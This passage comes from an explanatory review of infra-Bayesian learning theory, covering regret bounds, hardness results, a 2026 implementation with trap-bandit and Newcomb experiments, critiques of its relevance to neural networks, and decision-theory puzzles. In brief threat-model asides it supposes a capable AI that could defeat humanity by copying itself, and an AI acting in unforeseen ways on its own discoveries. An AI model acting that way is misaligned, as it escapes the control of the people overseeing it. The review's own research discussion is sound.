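For Kosoy's linear bandits, the method improves the dependence on the dimension of the class from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. The coefficient is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{D_W D_Z}$ and $\beta$ to $D_Z$, so $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{D_Z/T}$ and the first term of the bound is about

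$$T\cdot\sqrt{D_W D_Z}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{D_Z}{T}} = D_Z\sqrt{D_W T}.$$

The factors $R$ and $1/S$ remain in the full bound.

The method also covers robust Markov decision processes with $T$ separate episodes. For $h$ steps per episode, $s$ states and $a$ actions, regret is at most $\tilde O(h\sqrt{s^3 a T})$. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grew as $T^{2/3}$. The new bound is better only after many episodes, because it depends more heavily on the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put the rewards on the same scale, the two bounds are equal when $T = s^7a$, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

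Neither paper shows that its algorithm can run efficiently. Kosoy's thesis leaves the question for future work, and Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for decision processes is not efficient. That algorithm treats a complete policy for an episode as a single action. With only 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about a million billion. No one yet knows whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting. One exists for the case where the agent can see the moves of its opponent, Murphy, but Appel and Kosoy consider that case unnatural because Murphy stands for whatever the agent can't model.

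### Efficient learners and their limits

Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) found an efficient learner for a special case of the infra-Bayesian linear bandit. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, each of any dimension. The reward is linear in both, and each law consists of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret is at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{T})$. No learner can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, which have a lower bound of the same order.

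The learner never lists the possible laws. Instead it keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which summarizes the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has seen. An outcome $y$ of action $x$ has a penalty $p(x,y)$ that is small if the combination fits the ellipsoid and large if it doesn't. The learner scores each action by

$$\min_y\,\bigl[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\,\bigr]$$

and takes the action with the highest score. Murphy picks the outcome, but the penalty makes unfamiliar outcomes less useful to him. Actions that the learner has not tried therefore look attractive.

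The learner repeats its action until the number of repetitions times the penalty of the average outcome reaches 1, and then enlarges the ellipsoid to account for that average. A larger penalty can therefore end the run sooner. Each enlargement at least doubles a quantity that can't grow very large, so there are about $\log T$ enlargements. Each enlargement adds about $\lambda$ to the regret and each turn adds about $1/\lambda$, so the total is about $\lambda\log T + T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to about $\sqrt{T}$ gives the result. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$ using their notes.

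The action with the highest score can be found in polynomial time, although the problem looks difficult because it means maximizing over actions while Murphy minimizes over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak turn Murphy's choice into a second maximization. The combined problem has six quadratic constraints regardless of the number of dimensions, and a known polynomial-time algorithm solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints.

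This depends on the balls having no corners. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the natural shape is a simplex (a triangle for three outcomes), whose points are the probability distributions over those outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak proved that if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, no efficient learner exists unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists think is false.

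The difficulty arises even when the agent already knows the law. The proof uses a well-known hard problem called MAX-CUT, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For any network with $n$ points and $m$ links, Kosoy and Pathak construct a law under which the best action guarantees a reward of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{mn},$$

where $k$ is the largest number of links that any division can cut. A triangle has three points and three links, and a division can cut two of them, so the value is about 0.157. If an efficient learner existed, a programmer could play Murphy's part under this law, let the learner run, and read the answer to MAX-CUT from its actions.

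The problem is also hard if the outcomes form a ball but the actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat sides. A cube in $n$ dimensions has only $2n$ sides but $2^n$ corners, and the best action may be at any corner. In an ordinary linear bandit, finding the best action in a polytope is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, so the difficulty comes from Murphy. A further result shows that learning can be hard even when finding the best action under a known law is easy.

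| Class of laws | Known growth of regret | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions, one-step problems | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes, with adversarial bandit algorithms |
| Linear equations, actions and outcomes in balls | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |
| Linear equations, outcomes in a simplex | $\sqrt{T}$ | No, under the usual assumption about NP |
| Linear equations, actions in a polytope | $\sqrt{T}$ | No, under the usual assumption about NP |
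| Episodic robust decision processes | $\sqrt{T}$ | Unknown |

The negative results concern the hardest cases in each class, so an algorithm might still do well on problems that occur in practice. But they rule out an efficient general method for some of the simplest laws in the theory. Other ways of dropping realizability lead to similar problems. Kosoy and Pathak point out that matching the best of a set of strategies, without assuming that any hypothesis is true, is often intractable even where the realizable version is easy.

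### The first implementation

In a May 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues in a mentored research programme described the first infra-Bayesian learning agent that runs on a computer. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so an action never affects what is possible later.

An infradistribution is usually an infinite set of pairs $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which a computer can't store directly. But the agent needs only the lowest value that any pair gives to a policy, and most pairs never give it. The program therefore stores only the extreme points, which are like the corners of a polygon. For example, if the belief is that the chance of rain is between 10% and 25%, the program stores only 10% and 25%.

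When the agent makes an observation, the program updates each stored pair by

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\bigr).$$

$L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the reward of each history, so the update adds the expected reward from the histories ruled out by the observation to the constant. This operation turns straight lines into straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and the program only has to update the corners it already has.

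The last step rescales the pairs so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1. In the earlier example of an agent that sees a coin land and names a side, both environments have a weight of 0.5 after heads, and their constants are 0.5 and 0.25. A reward of 0 is then worth 0.25, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.75. The program subtracts 0.25 from the constants and then divides the weights and constants by 0.5, which gives both environments a weight of 1 and constants of 0.5 and 0. Saying "tails" is now worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0, so the agent still prefers "tails".

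To choose an action, the program finds the lowest value that any stored pair gives each candidate policy, then follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. This works well for small problems, but the number of pairs can grow quickly. With an ordinary prior over several laws, each way of choosing one extreme point from each law gives a pair, so 20 laws with two extreme points each can produce $2^{20}$ pairs, about a million.

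As a first check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single pair, so Murphy had no choice to make. In four bandit problems, the agent's results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

The next test has two arms, like a pair of slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in any way within these limits on every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. If the first arm pays 0.7 on average and the second 0.4, the agent gets 0.3 less per turn than it could have. An agent that always pulled the first arm could get 0.5 less per turn, if that arm paid 0.3 on average and the second 0.8.

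This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents. Each one tested was certain of a single pair of probabilities at a corner of the allowed range, so some preferred the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it would choose the same arm as the infra-Bayesian. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, which the allowed range alone doesn't determine.

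### The trap bandit

In the most informative experiment, the agent must learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. The world is also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents instead assign a probability to the world being risky.

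The reported numbers fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. The trapped arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to expected regret. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4.

Aryal and colleagues tested two kinds of Bayesian agent. The greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. The Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true.

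| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
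| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trapped arm once, learns which arm has the higher reward, and then avoids that arm. A greedy Bayesian that correctly expects risk does equally well, but one that assigns risk a 1% probability typically pulls the trapped arm more than 60 times. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent still avoids the higher-reward arm almost every time. Its median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

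The infra-Bayesian agent outperforms the greedy Bayesian only because the prior is badly wrong. If the probability of risk is $q$, avoiding the better arm loses an average of $0.4(1-q)$ per pull and choosing it loses $9.6q$. These losses are equal when $q$ is 4%, so a greedy Bayesian that began with a 50% or even a 10% chance of risk would also have avoided the better arm once it knew which one it was. Aryal and colleagues tested only 1% and 99%. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that worst-case reasoning protects an agent whose designer has badly underestimated a danger, though the agent steadily loses some reward when the danger is absent.

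Because of that steady loss, the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of turns, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the experiment compares the agent with someone who knows exactly which world it is in, while the theorems compare it with someone who knows only the law. If the law leaves open whether the world is risky, someone who knows only the law would also choose the worse arm, which guarantees 0.3 a turn.

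The experiments also don't show how much of the result depends on infra-Bayesianism in particular. Aryal and colleagues discuss robust reinforcement learning, which also plans for the worst case, but they compare their agent only with Bayesian ones. In the test with two ranges of probabilities, any method that maximizes the guaranteed reward would choose the second arm. The paper also doesn't compare the full update rule with a simpler one that leaves out the constants.

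### A predictor with known accuracy

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Here the closed box holds 10 dollars or nothing, and an open box always holds 1 dollar. The agent takes only the closed box with probability $p$ and both boxes otherwise. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ knows $p$ and fills the closed box with probability

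$$p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha).$$

The agent's expected reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 dollar whenever it takes both boxes:

$$10\bigl[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\bigr] + (1-p) = (20\alpha-11)\,p + 11 - 10\alpha.$$

The reward rises with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls with $p$ if $\alpha$ is below 0.55. At 0.55, every policy earns 5.50 dollars on average. In the simulations, the agent found the best policy on both sides of this threshold. With a perfect predictor, it took only the closed box and earned 10 dollars, whereas taking both boxes would have earned 1 dollar.

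The agent had nothing to learn because it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It also had no Knightian uncertainty, so Murphy had no choice to make. Any program that applied the formula above to every policy on its list would have done the same. The test shows that the software can represent an environment that responds to the agent's policy, but not that the agent could discover such an environment.

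Aryal and colleagues listed three open challenges: larger classes of hypotheses, continuous states and function approximation (the technique that lets neural networks handle large problems). They said some further work was already under way and that the main goal was to handle problems with several steps. Their agent doesn't use any of the algorithms for which Kosoy, Appel and Pathak proved regret bounds, so those bounds don't apply to it.

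## Does the theory say anything about trained neural networks?

The first working infra-Bayesian agent, from 2026, stores an explicit list of the possibilities it considers, which a programmer can read. The most capable AI systems are instead neural networks, which are formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges them to reduce the network's errors on its training data, a method called gradient descent. Nobody gives the network a class of laws, and nobody knows how to read one out of its weights. A theorem about an agent that has a prior over laws therefore need not hold for such a network.

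Regret depends only on how an agent acts, so a neural network that behaved with low regret under some class of laws would have the theorems' guarantee, whatever its internal design. In 2023 Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as "just a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm".

But ordinary training gives little reason to expect low regret of this kind. Gradient descent reduces the average loss over the training examples, while regret under a law depends on the worst case the law allows. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 in one situation out of a thousand and no loss in the others, so its average loss in training is 0.001. If Murphy can choose the situation under a law, he picks the bad one every time, and the loss is 1 on every turn. None of the regret bounds that Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have proved applies to a network trained by gradient descent.

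### Napoleon's schoolteacher

Matolcsi gave the fullest version of this doubt in February 2023, in a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism written towards the end of his fellowship under Kosoy. He began with the best case for studying ideal agents, using chess as his example. Nobody can predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, or of the chess program AlphaZero, by examining their neurons. But both play roughly like minimax, a procedure that follows every line of play to the end and assumes the opponent always replies as well as possible. No computer can run minimax on a full game of chess, but we can still prove, for example, that it won't fall for the scholar's mate, a checkmate in four moves, and then expect the same of Kasparov and AlphaZero.

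Matolcsi accepted that capable agents might approximate an ideal in this way, but he doubted that they would be close to it by the time they became dangerous. He imagined the first AI able to defeat humanity as about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller combined, with an immense ability to copy itself. Napoleon was a Bayesian only in the weak sense that he pursued some goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. He may have been slightly more of an infra-Bayesian, since people prepare for the worst. But Matolcsi argued that knowing the mathematical difference between Bayesianism and infra-Bayesianism would not have helped a British general predict Napoleon's movements, or his schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. He expected the first transformative AI to be a "heuristic kludgery-machine", as people are, but with an alien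 type of kludge.

Matolcsi considered two ways around the problem. Engineers could build the first such AI on principles they understand, which he took to be a big part of Kosoy's plan, but he expected opaque training methods to produce one sooner. Or theorists could work out in what sense deep learning, the training of large neural networks, approximates an ideal agent. He favored a better theory of deep learning, but guessed that it would describe something very different from any ideal agent, just as a successful theory of the human brain would.

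Matolcsi also found fewer results than he expected. He had assumed from the pages of formulas that the theory already solved most of the problems it set out to address. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximizes expected reward using Solomonoff induction. In retrospect he thought this was natural, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. He believed Kosoy agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would be especially fruitful.

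Matolcsi hoped someone would write a follow-up in a year or two, and listed what it should cover, including better performance guarantees and a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. Researchers have since made progress on both. This doesn't resolve the objection about Napoleon, because each new bound applies to a particular algorithm and not to a system that loosely resembles it.

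An earlier critic, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, also traced part of the disagreement to Kosoy's starting point. He published *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* in September 2021 and said he had low confidence in it. He admired Kosoy's knowledge and insight but had trouble understanding some of her views. He attributed this partly to how she explained them and partly to assumptions and beliefs that they did not share.

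### Real systems as approximations

Kosoy doesn't claim that real AI systems will be infra-Bayesian agents. According to Matolcsi, who answered questions about the theory in April 2023, Kosoy expects them to approximate such agents at best, just as they would only approximate Bayesian agents, and guesses that looking at them this way will still give useful insights. Matolcsi was "pretty doubtful" that it would.

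Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so a researcher can count how often a program departs from perfect play in those positions. Nobody can similarly measure how closely a language model approximates an infra-Bayesian agent, because nobody has said which laws the model is supposed to be considering.

A narrower test is possible, because infra-Bayesian agents bet differently from Bayesian ones. Suppose a bet wins 1.10 dollars or loses 1 dollar. On a coin known to be fair it gains 5 cents on average, so an agent that only wants more money accepts it. Now suppose all the agent knows about another coin is that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats this range as Knightian uncertainty refuses to bet on heads, because the worst case is

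$$0.4\times 1.10 - 0.6\times 1 = -0.16,$$

and refuses to bet on tails for the same reason. A Bayesian agent must think at least one side has a probability of 0.5 or more, so it accepts a bet on that side. An agent that simply dislikes risk might refuse to bet on either coin.

A researcher could offer a trained model many such bets. If it accepted the bets on fair coins, refused those on unknown coins, and became willing to bet on the unknown coins as it saw more flips, this would be some evidence for Kosoy's view. If its answers changed with the wording, neither ideal would describe it well. Even the result that favors Kosoy could have another explanation, since people often refuse bets on unknown odds and a language model could have learned to do the same from their writing.

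Kosoy has suggested a looser connection as well. Around the end of 2023 she told the interviewer Will Petillo that engineers might design networks by analogy with simpler algorithms that theorists understand. Her example was Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which gives a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the learner corrects one entry:

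$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the correction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The table converges to the right values if there are finitely many states and actions, the learner keeps trying every combination, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. Correcting one estimate then changes many others, so the convergence proof no longer applies, and training sometimes fails to converge.

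Engineers got a good design from this analogy, but not the guarantee. A network modeled on infra-Bayesianism would likewise lack the theory's guarantees. It might be usefully cautious, but only experiments could show this. To credit the theory in particular, researchers would also have to show that the network did better than one that was pessimistic in some simpler way.

### Do capable minds converge on it?

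A stronger claim is that real systems will come closer to the ideal as they improve. Kosoy gave Petillo the first half of the argument for this, which she credited to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She argued that a crude search that selects strongly enough for success in the open world will eventually find highly capable agents, as evolution did when it produced the human brain, but that no comparable pressure favours agents that share human values.

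This is a reason to expect capable agents, but they could still reason in many different ways. When a reader asked whether sufficiently optimized agents would look infra-Bayesian, Matolcsi reported that Kosoy guessed they would. One familiar argument that agents will converge on Bayesian reasoning is that non-Bayesian agents can be led through a series of bets that is certain to lose them money, so competition should remove them. Matolcsi answered that an infra-Bayesian agent with enough computing power plans ahead and avoids any series of deals that would leave it worse off than doing nothing. This kind of competition therefore wouldn't favor either Bayesian or infra-Bayesian agents over the other.

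The reader thought training might also favor Bayesian agents because, if few training situations are hostile, an agent that always assumes the worst will usually earn less reward than one that doesn't. The 2026 implementation did much worse than a Bayesian agent in worlds that were nearly all safe, so training that rewarded average results there would have selected the Bayesian agent.

Matolcsi thought Kosoy would reply that no real agent can be fully Bayesian, since none can describe the whole world. But he suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would also need infeasibly detailed laws to work well, which would make both ideals unreachable. He agreed that infra-Bayesianism seemed unnecessarily paranoid. He guessed that only the basic insight of Bayesianism, that an agent updates on evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule, would help anyone understand how an AI thinks.

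If convergence is real, more capable models should give more consistent answers in the betting test and refuse bets in the infra-Bayesian pattern without having been trained to. If they instead became more consistent by settling on a single probability for every event, that would count against Kosoy's guess. Even if AI systems do converge on the ideal, it would be little help with the first dangerous ones if they reach it only long after becoming dangerous.

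### Compositional learning theory

Kosoy also hopes to explain deep learning. As she described it to Petillo, engineers mostly used trial and error to find the details that make networks work. Theorists can't yet explain why those details work, or even describe the class of hypotheses that a network learns in practice. They know the class doesn't include every hypothesis the network could express, because for some problems, neither gradient descent nor any other efficient algorithm can find the weights that would give perfect answers.

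Since networks succeed anyway with text, sound and images, Kosoy infers that the real world has some general property that makes it learnable. She speculates that the property is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts and that processes at different scales of space and time are largely separate. Compositional learning theory is her attempt to make this precise. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she says the theory would show how an algorithm can exploit this structure to exponentially reduce the data and computation it needs. It might explain why deep learning generalizes beyond its training examples, or lead to rival algorithms with strong guarantees.

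Other researchers have reached a similar idea by studying networks. In *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues argue that any theory of deep learning must include compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from a fairly small number of subfunctions (polynomial in the number of inputs), each depending on only a few inputs.

Specifying an arbitrary function of 32 yes-or-no inputs requires listing its value for each of the $2^{32}$ combinations, about 4.3 billion. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on until one is left, it consists of 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subfunctions. Each subfunction has two inputs and can be specified with four values, so the whole function takes 124 values instead of 4.3 billion.

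There is also some evidence that networks use this kind of structure. *Towards a theory of deep learning for hierarchical and compositional data*, a 2025 talk, models text with grammars that repeatedly split larger units into smaller ones, as a sentence splits into phrases and then words. Deep networks can use this hierarchy to learn from less data than simpler, shallow models need.

Compositional sparsity can't be the whole explanation, though. For example, a function might output whether an odd number of inputs in some secret group are switched on. The 31 subfunctions above are enough to compute it. But if a learner's guess about the group is wrong by a single input, its answers are right exactly half the time. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and here there are almost none, so it does badly when the group is large. A successful theory would have to explain which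 compositional functions are easy to learn and why the real world contains so many of them.

The theory could then face a direct test. It should predict, from a new task's structure, how much data a network needs to learn the task, before anyone trains the network. Networks that easily learned tasks without the structure, or failed at many tasks with it, would count against the theory. A rival algorithm that matched deep learning on ordinary tasks would be even stronger evidence for the theory.

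Such a success would support Kosoy's wider agenda more than infra-Bayesianism. Her funding proposal lists compositional learning theory as one of three main areas of work and mentions infra-Bayesianism under another, the study of several interacting agents. Kosoy proposes to combine a theory of deep learning with her theory of agents to prove things about trained networks. Until someone connects the two theories, an explanation of why networks generalize would not show whether they have low regret under a class of laws.

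Kosoy has said there is a better than even chance of a "pretty good theory" of deep learning within a decade, though not everyone expects it to come from her part of the field. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of posts on LessWrong, argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and objectives. It predicts that a useful theory will build on singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the different weights that fit the data equally well. Kosoy conceded to Petillo that researchers in that area worked much more closely with experiments than she did. The *Learning Theory* agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also starts from the training process. It aims to explain how training leads a network to generalize in one way instead of another, and to turn the answers into means of control.

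### Glass boxes against black boxes

In spring 2025, a discussion on Demski's LessWrong page turned to whether infra-Bayesianism could lead to a safer technology that AI companies would choose to adopt. One commenter predicted that any version able to compete with large language models would be a modest change to how companies train those models as agents, or to the software around them. The change would encourage a model to be conservative in unfamiliar situations, and the theory would only partly justify it.

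The commenter's first reason was that a language model already learns to pick up patterns from the text in front of it, and it was hard to see what infra-Bayesianism could add to pure prediction. The second was that learning theorems usually assume no traps, whereas an agent acting in the real world can do permanent harm. If engineers used the theory only as a loose guide, few of its theorems would carry over, leaving some sort of pessimism about uncertainty. The commenter said that the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen had sometimes taken roughly this approach without relying on infra-Bayesian results.

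Kosoy answered that she didn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess was Physicalist Superimitation. In this proposal, an AI uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to identify its user as a computation running in the universe, then infers the user's values. The commenter agreed that the language-model route probably wouldn't work, but thought it was the one to consider if companies had to switch within about two years. The commenter didn't expect explicitly Bayesian "glass-box" methods to compete soon with "massive black-box models" at tasks like predicting language.

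Demski accused the commenter of lacking imagination. He thought some neural architectures close to current ones could become agents without whole chains of reasoning being trained on a reward signal. Today's approach resembles model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns directly which actions lead to reward. Demski preferred something closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan, because people could inspect such an agent more easily. He called the idea "super speculative". The commenter replied that this approach would have great difficulty catching up with language models and might by default be less transparent than they are.

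A system would settle much of this if it came close to ordinary language models on the same tasks and let people see which hypotheses it was using. The 2026 implementation lets people see its hypotheses, but only for small problems with no states.

Kosoy would not discuss heuristic versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought spreading them could be dangerous. She had also declined to tell Petillo what might make AI more powerful. The commenter accepted this but said that the conversation could then make no meaningful progress. Secrecy makes sense if a heuristic version would speed up the development of dangerous AI. But outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished idea is promising, weak or nonexistent. They can judge the theory's practical value only from what its researchers publish, which so far includes no infra-Bayesian neural network. Because researchers may be withholding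 work, the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that a good heuristic version is impossible.

### Does theory have to come first?

Kosoy's main answer in that discussion was that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which practical approaches are promising. She had explained why to Petillo. Measurements of existing AI systems may show a steady trend, but without a theory nobody knows how far it will continue. The systems may suddenly behave differently, or engineers may switch to other algorithms. Trial and error works for ordinary faults, but not for a failure that kills everyone. Kosoy compared this to climate science without physics, in which people could see temperatures and carbon dioxide rise together but argue forever about whether one caused the other.

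She also thinks that theorists can make progress with little new data, because an algorithm is a mathematical object. A mathematician can prove how an algorithm behaves, whereas a physicist needs data to work out the mass of a particle. Such a proof still needs assumptions about the world the algorithm runs in, and those assumptions are missing for trained networks. Kosoy agrees that experiments and theory should guide each other and told Petillo that she hoped to set up an experimental group.

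Matolcsi doubted that theory could ever give enough confidence. One example was a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms from random fluctuations long after the stars have burned out. An AI that maximizes some fixed value might discover that such minds matter enormously and act on this in unforeseen ways. Kosoy's plan, as he understood it, was to prove that the AI would behave acceptably in every scenario, including those no human had thought of. Matolcsi preferred an AI that told people what it had discovered and let them decide. Kosoy replied that her arguments on such questions could easily be wrong, but that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to understand those questions than philosophical debate.

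The commenter on Demski's page asked whether anyone could ever "complete" a theory of agents. Kosoy said she meant complete in the way that the theory of computational complexity is complete. Many of that theory's central conjectures were unproved, but researchers knew exactly what complexity was and could determine it for many problems of interest. The commenter agreed. By the same standard, a complete theory of agents would have to let someone work out whether a particular AI design was safe, at least under stated conjectures. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't yet do this for any neural network.

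The case for putting theory first also depends on how much time is left. In 2025, Kosoy thought that no method was likely to reduce the danger much within two years, but that more than 15 years probably remained. If she is wrong about the 15 years, people will have to choose between practical methods before the theory is ready. AI may speed up work on the theory. A later reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* noted that many people talk about automating alignment research but few think hard about what the automated researchers should do. The reviewer suggested having them work on Kosoy's problems. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound is an early example of such work.

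One successful prediction would greatly strengthen Kosoy's argument. She told Petillo that if theorists proved that a certain kind of failure is common to most learning systems, and experimenters also found it in trained networks, engineers would find it harder to treat each case as a separate fault to patch. She didn't give an actual example. The argument would be weaker if researchers without any such theory kept correctly predicting the behavior of much larger and quite different systems from tests on smaller ones.

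## Does it solve the open problems of agent foundations?

Infra-Bayesianism is also meant as a contribution to agent foundations, the basic theory of goal-directed agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that people often ask why each puzzle in this field matters for AI alignment. She answered that if an AI lacks the ability a puzzle is about, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has the ability but nobody understands why, it is probably not aligned.

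Kosoy traces several of these puzzles to non-realizability. In April 2022 she told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent, so none of the agent's hypotheses can match its environment exactly. Agents that model one another have the same difficulty. If she is right, a theory that drops realizability should make progress on these puzzles without treating each one separately.

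### Newcomb-like problems

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe Newcomb-like problems as ones where something else in the world behaves like the agent, such as a near copy or a good simulation. The agent's choice is then linked to things it doesn't cause, and theories of rational choice differ on whether the agent should consider that link when choosing.

In Newcomb's original problem, the open box holds $1,000 and the closed box holds $1 million or nothing, depending on the prediction. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence about what is in the closed box, so it takes only that box and gets $1 million.

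Unlike an ordinary environment, which responds to what the agent has done, the predictor responds to what the agent would do. A law can represent this with a set of environments, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. Murphy chooses among them, so he has to be kept from choosing one where the prediction is false. The 2020 posts did this with the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an enormous reward if the prediction is false.

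Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, from December 2025, has a neater solution. If the agent does something the predictor did not foresee, that branch of events disappears, and the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1. Gelb interprets the shortfall as the probability of a logical contradiction. The shortfall adds no loss, so Murphy, who tries to raise the agent's loss, gains nothing from a false prediction.

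One of Gelb's examples is a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner a million dollars. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of two statements is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. The expected losses, in dollars, are:

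| Owner's policy | Murphy has the blackmailer expect payment | Murphy has the blackmailer expect refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,990 | 0 | 10,990 |
| Refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The infra-Bayesian owner refuses to pay, which is the best policy. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because someone who pays after getting the letter can be sure there are no termites, even though paying has no effect on whether there are any.

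In another example, counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Both causal and evidential decision theory recommend not paying once the coin has landed heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, a policy that gains 4,950 dollars on average.

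These two puzzles are better tests than Newcomb's original problem. Kosoy pointed out around 2024 that if Newcomb's game repeats, almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to take only the closed box, because that choice pays more. She added that ordinary reinforcement learning fails on repeated versions of the other two puzzles.

Gelb also gives a general method for turning a problem of this kind into a law, and a theorem about when the law leads to the right policy, a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this condition fails if a bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy.

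Infra-Bayesianism fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Murphy, the imagined adversary who picks the worst case for the agent, can make the predictor expect the agent to take both boxes, so the predictor leaves that box empty. The agent never sees the box full, so it can never prove the prediction wrong. It can settle for 1,000 dollars a round and still have low regret, although the best policy earns a million.

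Adding a little noise fixes this. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. Whenever the box happens to be full, an agent that takes only the full box contradicts the false prediction, and that branch disappears. If Murphy makes the same false prediction every time, only about 37% of the probability is left after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. In a long enough game, Murphy does better to predict correctly in most rounds. Kosoy also considers pseudocausality a natural condition because a real agent is never certain what problem it faces, so if it saw something it thought impossible, it should conclude that it was in a different problem.

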